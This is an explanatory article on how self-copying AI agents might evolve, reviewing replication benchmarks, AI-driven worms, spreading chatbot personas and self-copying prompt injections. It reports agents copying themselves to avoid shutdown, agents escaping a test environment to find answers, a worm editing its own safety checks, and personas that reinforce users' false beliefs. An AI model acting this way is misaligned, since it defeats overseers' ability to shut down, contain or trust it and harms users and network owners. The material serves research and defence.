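# Evolution among self-copying AI agents: variation, selection and the spread of harmful variants

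## What evolution requires and what an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps. The model reads the task, picks an action such as running a command or sending a message, reads the result and picks the next action. Agents are software, so anyone who holds the files can copy them, and an agent that can run commands may be able to copy itself. If the copies differ, pass their differences on to their own copies and multiply at different rates, the mix of agents changes over time much as a population of bacteria does, even if nobody planned it. Biologists call this evolution by natural selection. Researchers disagree about how close AI agents are to evolving this way.

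In a simple, invented case, an agent runs on a rented server with a standing instruction to copy itself to another server every two days. It makes two copies and shuts down. One copy is faithful, but in the other a copying error has changed "every two days" to "every day". If all later copies keep running and servers are plentiful, the faithful copy and its descendants double every two days and number 32 after ten days. The altered copy and its descendants double every day and number 1,024. The altered kind has grown from half of the population to 97 per cent, although nobody selected it and neither kind has any desire to spread.

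### Three conditions

The usual list of requirements for such a process comes from *The Units of Selection*, in which the geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they reproduce (inheritance). Lewontin's later versions require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait itself. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, by the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), explains why this is enough. If tall people have more children than short people, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many children people have.

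Evolution requires all three. If a model file is copied bit for bit a million times, the last copy is identical to the first. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) classifies this as replication that cannot evolve, because there is no variation for selection to act on.

Inheritance can fail while the other two conditions hold. Suppose the slip in the invented case changed the instruction only in the running agent's working memory, and the agent's copying routine reads the instruction from an unchanged file on disk. The altered agent still copies itself every day, but every copy gets the old instruction. However many copies it makes, it remains the only fast agent, and the change is lost when its server goes down.

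The remaining condition fails when a difference is inherited but has no effect on copying. Hintze built tiny language models that reproduce by writing out a program, which then trains their offspring. In one model, the word "ever" had turned into "evs." inside a comment, which the computer skips. All 20 of that model's offspring carried the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those. The misspelling was an inherited variation, but it gave its carriers no advantage. Such traits become common or vanish by luck, a process biologists call drift.

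Evolution does not require scarcity, genes or random variation. Lewontin points out that if two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, their proportions will still shift if one divides faster. The slower strain doesn't die out under those conditions, though. Similarly, the 32 ordinary agents above are multiplying too, and come under pressure only when servers run short or somebody starts removing agents. Lewontin requires offspring to resemble their parents but doesn't specify what carries the resemblance, so a text file will do. Godfrey-Smith allows for variation that is already biased towards what works, which matters because an agent might rewrite its own instructions on purpose and its copies would inherit the result.

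However, a population can meet all three conditions without changing, because other processes can weaken or cancel the effect of selection. Godfrey-Smith uses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which wealth runs in families and the wealthy have more offspring. In a worked version with twelve individuals, the slope of the line that predicts offspring's wealth from parents' wealth is 0.74, a strong resemblance. Yet the next generation has the same distribution of wealth as the last, because some offspring end up poorer than their parents, which cancels the gain from the wealthy having more offspring. Similarly, if a model tends to turn an odd instruction back into ordinary wording each time it writes out a copy, an agent with that instruction could copy itself faster than its rivals without the instruction becoming more common.

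### The parts of an agent, and what a copy inherits

A bacterium passes on nearly everything it needs in one cell, but the parts of an AI agent are more loosely connected, and a copy may include only some of them.

The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model responds. They are stored in a file, which is often large. At two bytes per number, a model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes. The scaffold (also called a harness) is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The prompt is the text that the model reads at the start of a run, including its role, rules and task. For most agents, memory means notes that the agent writes to files while it works and reads later. The agent also needs a computer with suitable chips, or a paid service that runs the model on a company's machines and sends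 back the answers.

A copy can inherit everything on that list that is a file. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, name prompts, memories, adapters (small files of extra weights that adjust a model), tools, code and policies as things that may persist from one agent to the next. A copy can't inherit hardware and has to find its own. Hintze argues that this dependence does not disqualify a replicator (anything that gets copied and whose copies can be copied in turn), since every known organism relies on surroundings it did not make. People need amino acids from their food, and viruses use their host's entire machinery for reproduction.

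How much an agent passes to its copy depends a good deal on where its weights are stored. If the agent runs a freely downloadable model on its own server, it may be able to send the weights to another machine. If it uses a company's model over the internet, the weights stay with the company. The copy then gets the scaffold, the prompt, the notes and perhaps the access key, a password that tells the company which account to charge. Copying the key doesn't copy the money behind it, so a hundred copies that share a key draw on one account, and the company can cut them all off by cancelling it. The company can also replace the model, which changes every descendant at once without inheritance.

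Hintze's point about exact copies is true of the weight file, the largest part of an agent, but it does not settle whether the whole agent can evolve. An agent whose weights never change can still pass on an altered prompt or a longer file of notes, and two agents with identical weights but different notes may behave very differently.

### Another instance, or a copy that keeps itself going

Companies already run AI agents in large numbers, and most of this has little to do with self-copying. A firm might start a thousand instances (running copies) of a customer-service agent at nine in the morning and stop them at six. The firm decides how many to run, pays for them and chooses the version.

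Evolution can still occur in that setting if the firm keeps the versions that perform best and builds the next ones from them, as a breeder does with dogs. Godfrey-Smith treats the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant for the definition, but it matters a great deal for control, because an operator who chooses which agents get copied can also stop copying them.

A copy that keeps itself going has much more to do. It needs a machine to run on and a way to pay for it or avoid paying. It has to keep its access when somebody changes a password, restart after a crash, and set up further copies that can do the same. Rana and Singh propose two limits near the point where a copy can sustain itself. No agent should acquire cloud computers on its own, and none should deploy itself without supervision. They also want developers to check a system for five ingredients of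 an evolutionary loop. Three correspond roughly to Lewontin's conditions, and the other two are the ability to create new instances and access to outside resources such as browsers, command lines and cloud services.

In some intermediate cases, an agent starts helper agents for parts of a task, on the operator's account and with the operator's permission. The agent does the copying, but the operator pays for the copies. A rough test is whether anything keeps running when the operator stops paying. If nothing does, the number of copies is little evidence of whether the population could sustain itself.

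### Measuring which kind spreads

A few terms from biology let us quantify this process. A variant is a kind of agent that differs from others in a way its copies inherit. The invented case has two variants, the ordinary agent and the daily copier. A lineage is an agent together with its copies, their copies and so on. After ten days, the daily copier's lineage has 1,024 members.

Fitness is the average number of working copies that a variant leaves in a given environment. It needs a stated period as well. Over two days one daily copier turns into four agents and one ordinary agent into two, counting the originals, so their fitness is 4 and 2. If one counted only how many agents come out of each round of copying, the two kinds would tie, since every agent turns into two each time. Godfrey-Smith uses almost exactly this case to show that definitions based on the number of offspring alone go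 wrong. The standard repair is to work out the factor λ by which each kind grows per day, from the equation

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x),

where l(x) is the chance of reaching age x in days, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. Treat each copying as one agent splitting into two. The daily copier has two offspring at age one, so 1 = 2/λ and λ = 2. The ordinary agent has two at age two, so 1 = 2/λ² and λ = √2, or about 1.41.

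The same information is easier to read as a doubling time, the time a growing population takes to double. The doubling time is one day for the daily copier and two days for the ordinary agent. For programs that break into other people's computers, another useful measure is the reproduction number, the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects before somebody cleans it. If ten infected computers pass a program on to fifteen others, the number is 1.5. The infection grows if the number is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The reproduction number doesn't show how fast this happens, because it leaves out how long each round of infection takes. At a reproduction number of 2, a program that needs an hour per round could double 24 times in a day, while one that needs a week would not yet have doubled once.

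The word "working" in the definition of fitness matters too. In one of Hintze's experiments, the computer picked parents by how few resources they took to build, without checking whether their offspring could reproduce. By the seventeenth generation, a broken variant that barely trained its model filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the eighteenth generation.

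A variant's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin's best illustration comes from test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, which multiplies when mixed with the right enzyme and raw materials. When the tube contained a substance that hinders copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, ordinary RNA increases fourfold in a little over eight minutes, and the mutant seventeenfold. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every 1.0 minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The daily copier could even be at a disadvantage on a service that suspends any account starting more than one new server in two days. It might leave no working copies there, while the ordinary agent carried on.

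RNA has no aims. The resistant molecule became more common in the presence of the inhibitor without trying to survive. An AI agent may well pursue goals, because people gave it a task or because training left it with certain habits. A habit of avoiding shutdown would affect its fitness as any other trait might, but the argument from evolution does not depend on agents having that habit at the start.

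### Where the idea comes from

The idea that machines could evolve is older than computers. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a New Zealand newspaper a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in which machines evolve through their usefulness to people, as animals and plants do through natural selection. He expected machines to end up in charge, though people would still handle their reproduction. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of such designs, explains that his machine first follows a tape of instructions to build its offspring, then copies the tape for the offspring to keep, so an alteration to the tape becomes a heritable mutation. In 1953 Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first evolution experiments on a computer, using numbers that copied themselves along a strip of memory. In the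 1980s self-copying programs spread to other people's machines as computer viruses. The argument about AI risk is recent. Dan Hendrycks made it at length in 2023, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports that in April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may appear soon. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered that they had overstated how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry held to the warning but granted that the self-copying seen in AI systems so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

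## Can an AI agent copy itself? The tests so far

An agent has to get through five stages to make a copy that keeps itself going. It needs the weights of the model it runs on. It has to reach another machine, by renting one or breaking in. It then has to get the model and the scaffold running there. Somebody has to pay for the machine, or the copy has to keep it without paying. Finally, the copy must be able to do all of this again by itself. Failing any stage ends the attempt, so an agent that clears each one 90 per cent of the time would clear all five only 59 per cent of the time. Researchers have now tested every stage, but mostly in conditions that made at least one of them easy.

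The first broad set of tests, *RepliBench*, covered each stage of self-copying separately. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues ran it in 2025 for the UK government's AI Security Institute, giving five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, copy weights out of weakly protected storage and write programs that spread themselves. They struggled to pass the identity checks that companies run on new customers and to set up agents that would keep running for long.

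In 15 of the 20 task groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. This threshold is low, since an agent that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts would pass, but it may be fair because a real agent could often try again too. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves but were improving quickly. The institute (AISI) also cautioned that a model could pass every separate task and still fail to combine them.

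### Getting the weights

An agent built on a freely downloadable model can easily get its own weights, because they are already on the disk. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai used such models to test the copying process from start to finish. Their first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported that two systems had copied themselves. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then gave 32 systems ten tries each and found that 11 could copy themselves.

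Pan and colleagues counted a copy only if it was running, did everything the original did and would keep running if the original were shut down. An agent built on OpenAI's o1 can't make such a copy because only OpenAI has the model's weights, so the team tested mainly open models.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, the Berkeley AI safety group Palisade Research tested whether agents could break into a machine and install a model there, along with the agent's scaffold and prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but neither copied itself. They had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

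After that the new machine runs Qwen, so the next break-in depends on Qwen's skill. In the same study, Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights in 33 per cent of attempts. If Opus installed that model, the success rate would be 81 per cent for the first generation and 33 per cent for every later one, because the copies don't inherit Opus's skill. Only the Qwen figures therefore measure self-copying. The success rate doesn't simply rise with model size, since the older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has more than four times as many weights and succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts.

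To copy itself fully, a model like Opus would first have to steal its own weights from its developer. The RepliBench tasks come closest to testing this, and models succeeded at them only against simple security.

### Reaching another machine

In the Fudan tests, this stage required little of the agent because the researchers had given it access to the target, a container, which is a walled-off part of one physical server that behaves like a separate computer. Palisade's agents had to break in themselves, but Palisade had planted weaknesses for them to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by attacking it, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that he expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

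A larger test followed in June 2026, when a team around Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Older worms carried a fixed list of flaws to exploit, and companies could stop them by fixing those flaws. This worm instead uses an open model, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, to examine each machine, work out an approach and try another if the first fails.

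The team released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and installed a copy on 20.4. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, and exploited all three.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467* that the worm found a weakness about 80 per cent of the time, exploited it in about 53 per cent of cases and then installed a copy in 88 per cent, using ready-made copying tools for the last step. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37 per cent for the whole sequence. At that rate, two independent attempts would have a 60 per cent chance of at least one success, so a worm that often fails can still get through most of a network if it keeps trying. The researchers similarly say in Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven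 worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) that many copies working in parallel made up for the attempts that failed.

The test network was easy to attack, however. Every machine had at least one weakness and none had active protection, as the Czech newspaper article *Virus, který přemýšlí* (Lidovky.cz) points out. Even so, the worm needed days to reach half of the machines. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at the vendor TrustNet, argues in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that inconsistent settings, old systems and security software would hinder a worm on real company networks. He expects attackers to use AI for parts of an attack before anyone sees a worm like this one outside a laboratory.

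These objections suggest that such a worm would get less far, but they don't make this stage impossible. The researchers chose weaknesses that are common in real company networks, and many organisations take months to fix known flaws. Companies with real defences also get broken into. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test rather than for somewhere to install themselves.

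### Getting the model to run

Once inside, the agent has to transfer the weights and the scaffold, install any missing software, and start both. Pan and colleagues found that larger models did this more reliably, with the success rate rising from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. Some agents still succeeded in harder trials, with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space.

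But the larger models are also harder to move. At two bytes per weight, the smaller of those two takes up about 28 gigabytes and the larger about 246. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts objected to Palisade's study on these grounds, saying that anyone watching a company network would probably notice hundreds of gigabytes moving across it. The objection is weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up about 54 gigabytes and ran on a single data-centre processor in Palisade's tests.

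Guan and colleagues' worm deals with the problem by copying the model only to machines with a suitable graphics processor. A small device such as a sensor gets only the agent software and sends requests to an infected machine that has the model. Under Pan and colleagues' rule, the small device doesn't hold a full copy, because it can't reason once it loses contact with the larger machines. The average of 20.4 machines includes both kinds, so it overstates how many copies could have operated independently.

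Another way round the problem is to split one model across many weak devices. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, tried this in a study that Anthropic published on 12 October 2026. They ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open model from Google, on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, which are the successive steps in its calculation, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that speed, writing a thousand-token plan would take about 43 minutes.

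Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including Apple computers, small hobbyist boards and data-centre chips. It did better when it could read notes left by earlier generations.

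In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the television-box study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". The experiment shows that cheap devices together have enough memory to run a fairly capable model. But the team had bought the boxes, so no agent had to break into them, and at 43 minutes a page, an agent running on them would be very slow to break into anything else.

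### Paying for the machine, or holding on to it

Researchers have tested this stage least. A copy on a rented server needs an account and money, and the models in RepliBench often got stuck at the identity check. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* reports a hypothetical scenario from Anthropic's team in which a copy earns money by selling work on a freelancing site. In another hypothetical scenario, an agent uses stolen passwords to run on a company's paid service without copying its weights.

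The Toronto worm avoids computing bills by running on machines it has taken over. Nobody tried to remove it during the seven-day experiment, so the results can't show how long it would last against a defender. Guan and colleagues also deliberately gave it no means of hiding and no instructions to cover its tracks, both of which criminals might well add. The lack of defenders made the worm look more durable than it would be in practice, while the lack of concealment made it look less durable, and there is no good way yet to tell which matters more.

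Pan and colleagues tested a version of this problem. They told some agents to avoid being shut down, and in some runs the agents succeeded. In other trials, an agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and some agents then copied themselves without any explicit instruction to do so. All of these trials ran in containers on the researchers' own server, where the agents didn't have to pay for hosting or evade a security team. Surviving one shutdown command under those conditions is much easier than staying on a server whose owner checks the bill every month.

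### Repeating the process

A copy that can't make further copies leaves no descendants, however well it works. One RepliBench task was to install copies across a network and have those copies do the same. AISI reported that models struggled with tasks of this kind.

By 2026 researchers had seen longer chains. TokenFeed, a small news site, describes one from Palisade's study, in which a Qwen3.6 agent moved between computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes per hop and leaving a working copy in each country. If each hop succeeded 33 per cent of the time and the agent had only one try at each, it would complete three hops in a row about 4 per cent of the time, though more tries would improve the odds.

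The Toronto worm went further, reaching 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. Its code also changed as it spread. When a faulty check in the program crashed new copies on some machines, the parent deleted the check and tried again, Help Net Security reports. The worm also rewrote a list of blocked network addresses in its own code, although nobody had told it to. If later copies keep edits like these, the worm is passing on differences that its designers didn't choose.

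Anthropic's team also ran an end-to-end test on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The strongest open model in the study, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight in four of five runs and to seven in the other. None of the other open models could complete the sequence without direction from GLM-5.2. They could ask a larger model for help but made no good use of this option.

GLM-5.2 wasn't copying itself either. Its 744 billion weights take up more than a terabyte, too much for the imitation devices to run. It worked from a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, on each machine. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread at once. "Self-replicating" is therefore the wrong word for this test, though it fits Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's study and the copies of the Toronto worm that carried their own model.

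The break-in was also trivial, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledge in a passage that La Nouvelle Tribune quotes. Each imitation device had an entrance that required no password, so the researchers treat their result as an upper limit on what would happen in the real world. The set-up is plausible for the cheapest devices. Some off-brand TV boxes leave the factory with the same entrance open, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. Criminals have already hijacked more than two million devices, most of them boxes of this type, and combined them into a network called Kimwolf. The test provides no evidence about well-maintained phones or office computers.

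### Small models by the end of 2026

So far, the only models that pass Anthropic's end-to-end test are far too big for the devices they are supposed to infect. If small models keep improving at their past rate, the team expects them to have the necessary ability by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights could follow soon afterwards, as The Straits Times reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

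The forecast extends a trend in scores on a test that did not require models to get past a password. A small model could therefore meet the forecast on schedule and still be unable to break into a password-protected device. Slow hardware would also limit it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* reports Anthropic's estimate that parts of the process could take days on weak devices. Tom's Hardware stresses that nobody at Anthropic has shown a small model copying itself across consumer devices unaided.

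The gap may also close sooner than the scores of bare models suggest. Guan and colleagues got a model that fits on one graphics processor to spread for seven generations, although other researchers had dismissed such models as too weak for this kind of work. They give much of the credit to a scaffold that supplied the technical knowledge the model lacked. A better scaffold can therefore make an old model more dangerous without changing its weights. Their model still needed a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Anthropic's TV boxes had one to four gigabytes each.

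Experts disagree about how much of this to treat as a prediction. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, believes the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Geo News that the likelihood is unknown but above zero. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found Anthropic's results unsurprising but noted in ETV Bharat that nobody had independently verified them. For now, he worries more about people who use AI to improve their own attacks. Ladish's warning depends on a copy being able to stay on its machines while defenders try to remove it, which none of these tests has shown.

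Public reports up to the autumn of 2026 contain no confirmed case of an AI agent sustaining and copying itself outside a test. Lidovky.cz reported no known case in June. In October, Anthropic held that no fully autonomous replicator existed, according to the Financial Express article *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. In November, La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical.

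## Copying prompts, personas and notes without the model

Model weights caused most of the difficulty in those tests, but an agent can copy itself without them. If another machine can already access the same model, the agent needs to copy only the text that distinguishes it from other agents: its instructions, persona and notes.

In OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents that became popular in early 2026, the files that distinguish one agent from another come to only about 50 kilobytes, or roughly 8,000 words. Anyone can download the rest of the scaffold, and users usually pay a company for access to the model over the internet. Copying the files to a second installation that uses the same model therefore produces much the same agent.

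### Text compared with weights

Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself in Palisade's tests, is about a million times larger than those text files. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, its weights would take 12 hours to upload and the files 0.04 seconds. A security team might notice a model leaving its network but has little chance of noticing the files.

Copying the text costs almost nothing, and a small server can run the scaffold. The main expense is using the model, because the company that owns it charges for what each copy reads and writes. The total cost therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of busy copies, and idle copies add almost nothing.

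Fidelity is harder to compare because an exact copy of a prompt can fail to reproduce the agent's behaviour. Copy fidelity is the share of copies that are identical to the parent, and it is close to 100 per cent for any file that a computer duplicates. But weights largely determine how a model behaves, whereas a prompt only influences whichever model reads it. The same 50 kilobytes may therefore produce a rather different agent on another company's model, or on the same company's model after an update.

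A company that wants to cut off an agent renting its model has to find the account first. Model companies together process tens of trillions of tokens a day, so an inconspicuous agent could be hard to pick out. Closing an account would not stop a worm that carries its own model because, as Guan and colleagues point out, it relies on no outside service that somebody could monitor or disable. A text-based agent could reduce the risk of being cut off by switching between companies or falling back on an open model. If it ran the open model itself, it would have to copy the model's weights as well as its own text.

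### Agents made of files and a rented model

Agents of this kind have been called "personality self-replicators" since March 2026. The argument is that such an agent can copy itself by uploading its files to a server, installing the scaffold and starting it, using skills that models already have. RepliBench had already considered agents without their own weights in 2025, but OpenClaw made the necessary components available to many people.

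An agent can end up running without an owner's attention even if nobody intends it. An owner might tell an agent to keep itself running and then lose interest, or leave it with a working credit card. Some people might also release one on purpose because they like the idea. Once the owner's money runs out, the agent has to earn its own, perhaps through small online jobs, donations or fraud. By March 2026, people had let agents try many ways of earning money, mostly without success.

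An agent made of text can plan around obstacles and is small enough to send anywhere, an unusual combination among replicators. An ordinary computer virus copies itself easily but can't plan around unexpected obstacles. A model that carries its own weights may be able to, but its size makes it hard to move.

The practical objections are strong, though. Long tasks need an expensive model. One OpenClaw user found that his agent would do little without asking permission, and others pointed out that agents often fail the tests websites use to keep out bots. The best commercial models also tend to refuse plainly harmful work. Moltbunker, which advertised a network of servers where agents could copy themselves without a central gatekeeper, had no working demonstration and may have been a cryptocurrency scam.

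Even the person who set out the argument put the chance of serious harm from this source in 2026 below 20 per cent, not counting scams that people start themselves, because only a few companies sold models good enough for the job and those companies could intervene. That reasoning weakens as open models improve. The argument that agents could spread this way is based on what they could do at each step, and there is no documented example of one doing so by itself.

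### Personas that people pass on

A persona is a stable character that a model takes on, carried by its prompt, its memory or further training. In 2025 some personas spread because people copied them. Adele Lopez described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* after looking through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. Users, mostly of OpenAI's GPT-4o, reported that their chatbots had "awakened". The awakened personas shared an odd set of interests, above all spirals and their own consciousness, and many users began posting on their behalf.

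Some of these posts contained "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot. Others contained "spores", longer collections of text that define a particular persona so that it can continue elsewhere. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* mentions users who wanted to use spores to move a persona from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude. When Lopez tried a few seeds on the later ChatGPT 5, about half produced the intended kind of persona.

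A user who pastes a seed, likes the result and posts a new seed has completed one round of copying. If the new seed keeps a change that was made in the old one, the change is inherited. But the number of awakened personas is a poor measure of how often this happened. Lopez found almost none before January 2025 and a sudden rise around the start of April, and suspects that an update to GPT-4o on 27 March caused it. GPT-4o also produced these personas for people who had not asked for one. If an update makes a model more likely to write about spirals, thousands of users can get similar personas without any seed passing between them.

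CivAI reports that about 30 per cent of cases went on to involve a project such as spreading seeds or recruiting followers. Cases came to light largely because people posted about them, so the share among all users with such a persona is probably lower.

Lopez calls many of these relationships parasitic because the persona depends on a person whom it harms, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. A reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that users may be acting out of misguided altruism, believing that they are helping fellow beings in trouble. The persona is copied whatever the motive, but people who copy out of sympathy will favour personas that arouse it. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, notes that talk of parasites had so far been mostly descriptive and considers what the comparison predicts. One prediction is that, among seeds in circulation, those that lead more users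 to repost them should become more common. Testing this would require following individual seeds from user to user.

OpenAI suppressed most of the spread. It trained later models not to support these personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and finally removed GPT-4o from the chat interface, despite protests from attached users. The seeds are still online, but users who tried to move their personas to other models generally got poor imitations.

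### Moving a persona to new weights

A later experiment tested whether a persona could copy itself more accurately with access to fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples. The researchers took an awakened persona from Reddit whose prompt focuses on self-reference and includes set phrases for restoring the character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 224 conversations so that its weights would favour this persona, and used the resulting model as the parent.

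Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the parent's assistant. It explained what fine-tuning could do and asked the persona which traits a successor should keep. It used the answers to write a specification, which included ten topics, ten essential behaviours and eight things to avoid. Sonnet then played the user in 50 new conversations, and the parent answered in character. The researchers fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-4o on those 50 conversations alone. They also used the conversations to fine-tune Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

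To test whether the persona was stored in the weights, they removed the persona prompt and showed each model seven descriptions of what it might be. The model rated each description from −2 to +2, and its score was the rating for the persona minus the average of the other six. Ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08, the parent +0.88 and the GPT-4o offspring +1.38. Llama's score rose only from +0.25 to +0.42, a small change for a measure based on four trials per condition.

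The other test measured whether the parent could tell its offspring from itself. The parent read two answers to the same question, one its own and one from another model, and had to pick its own, so guessing would be right half the time. With the persona prompt restored to every model, the parent was right on 58 per cent of 50 questions against the GPT-4o offspring and on 52 per cent against Llama. The researchers took this as evidence of a faithful copy.

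That conclusion is too generous. With only 50 questions, the true rate behind the 58 per cent result could be anything from about 44 to 72 per cent. The parent was also an unreliable judge. Against an ordinary GPT-4o that had merely read the persona prompt, it picked its own answer only 22 per cent of the time, so it could tell the two apart but usually mistook the other model's answer for its own. Under an earlier version of the instructions, it had preferred Llama's answers to its own 74 per cent of the time, and the researchers reworded them to warn it against exaggerated versions of itself.

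When the GPT-4o offspring had no persona prompt, the parent told them apart 98 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning had changed what the offspring preferred to be, but the prompt still supplied most of what made their answers recognisable, so the short prompt matters more than the expensive fine-tuning to anyone copying a persona.

The persona also had a lot of help. People built the parent, provided the fine-tuning service and ran every stage, while Sonnet conducted the interview and wrote half of each training conversation. The persona contributed its preferences and style. The experiment stopped after one generation. The GPT-4o offspring existed only on OpenAI's servers, where the company could delete it. The Llama version was a weaker copy, as measured by the preference test, but anyone with the file and the hardware could keep it running.

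### Text that one agent passes to another

Text can also spread without people copying it if agents read each other's messages. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this a prompt injection. If the injected text also leads the agent to repeat it in its own messages, an agent that reads those messages may do the same.

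Researchers first demonstrated such a self-copying prompt, Morris II, in 2024. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits it with establishing that text could spread through AI applications like a worm, and credits the later *Prompt Infection* with showing the same among models that talk to one another directly. Guan and colleagues discuss RAGworm, which moved between AI email assistants as they forwarded messages, and distinguish these prompts from their own worm, in which a model plans each break-in. A self-copying prompt needs no plan because it spreads through channels that the agents already use.

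By 2026 such text could survive a restart, because many newer agents keep files that they reread each time they start. In *AgentWorm* (2026), researchers from Peking University and four other universities started an infection with a single message. The infection stayed in an agent's configuration, resumed after each restart and spread to every new agent that the infected one met. They tested it with five language models on a closed network. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reports infections spreading between different agent frameworks, also through stored files and without anyone clicking on anything.

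Unlike a self-sustaining agent, these prompts need no money of their own, because each agent they infect already has a server and a model that its owner pays for. But the owner can also clean the files or tighten the settings. *AgentWorm* found that the controls critical to breaking the cycle of infection existed but were not switched on in any of the public configurations it examined. This shows how exposed such agents were in early 2026, though the spread itself took place only in the laboratory.

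In all these studies, people wrote the text and designed it to spread. Self-copying text can also arise without a designer, as Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, showed at an artificial-life conference in 2024. They took three small open models with 0.5, 1.1 and 7 billion weights and fed each one its own output over and over. If M is the model and xₜ the text at step t, then

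xₜ₊₁ = M(xₜ),

and a text copies itself exactly when M(x) = x. The researchers also accepted cycles in which a text came back at regular intervals with others in between, provided that it recurred often enough.

The smallest model, Qwen, typically settled into such a pattern after 13 steps and the middle one, TinyDolphin, after 21. The largest, Mistral, lasted 191 steps on average and often kept the meaning while changing a few words, such as "essential" to "vital". In the published examples, which the researchers admit they cherry-picked, the two smaller models ended up producing polite offers of help. Each reply said the model would be happy to assist, which prompted another reply like it.

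Feeding a model its own output involves only one text at a time, so texts can't compete or multiply. Stenzel and colleagues also built a "soup" of three to five texts. At each step, a randomly chosen model read some of them and wrote a replacement for one. With Qwen and TinyDolphin, the texts became nearly identical but kept differing by about two characters, because one model added a space at the front while the other removed a space at the end and added a line break.

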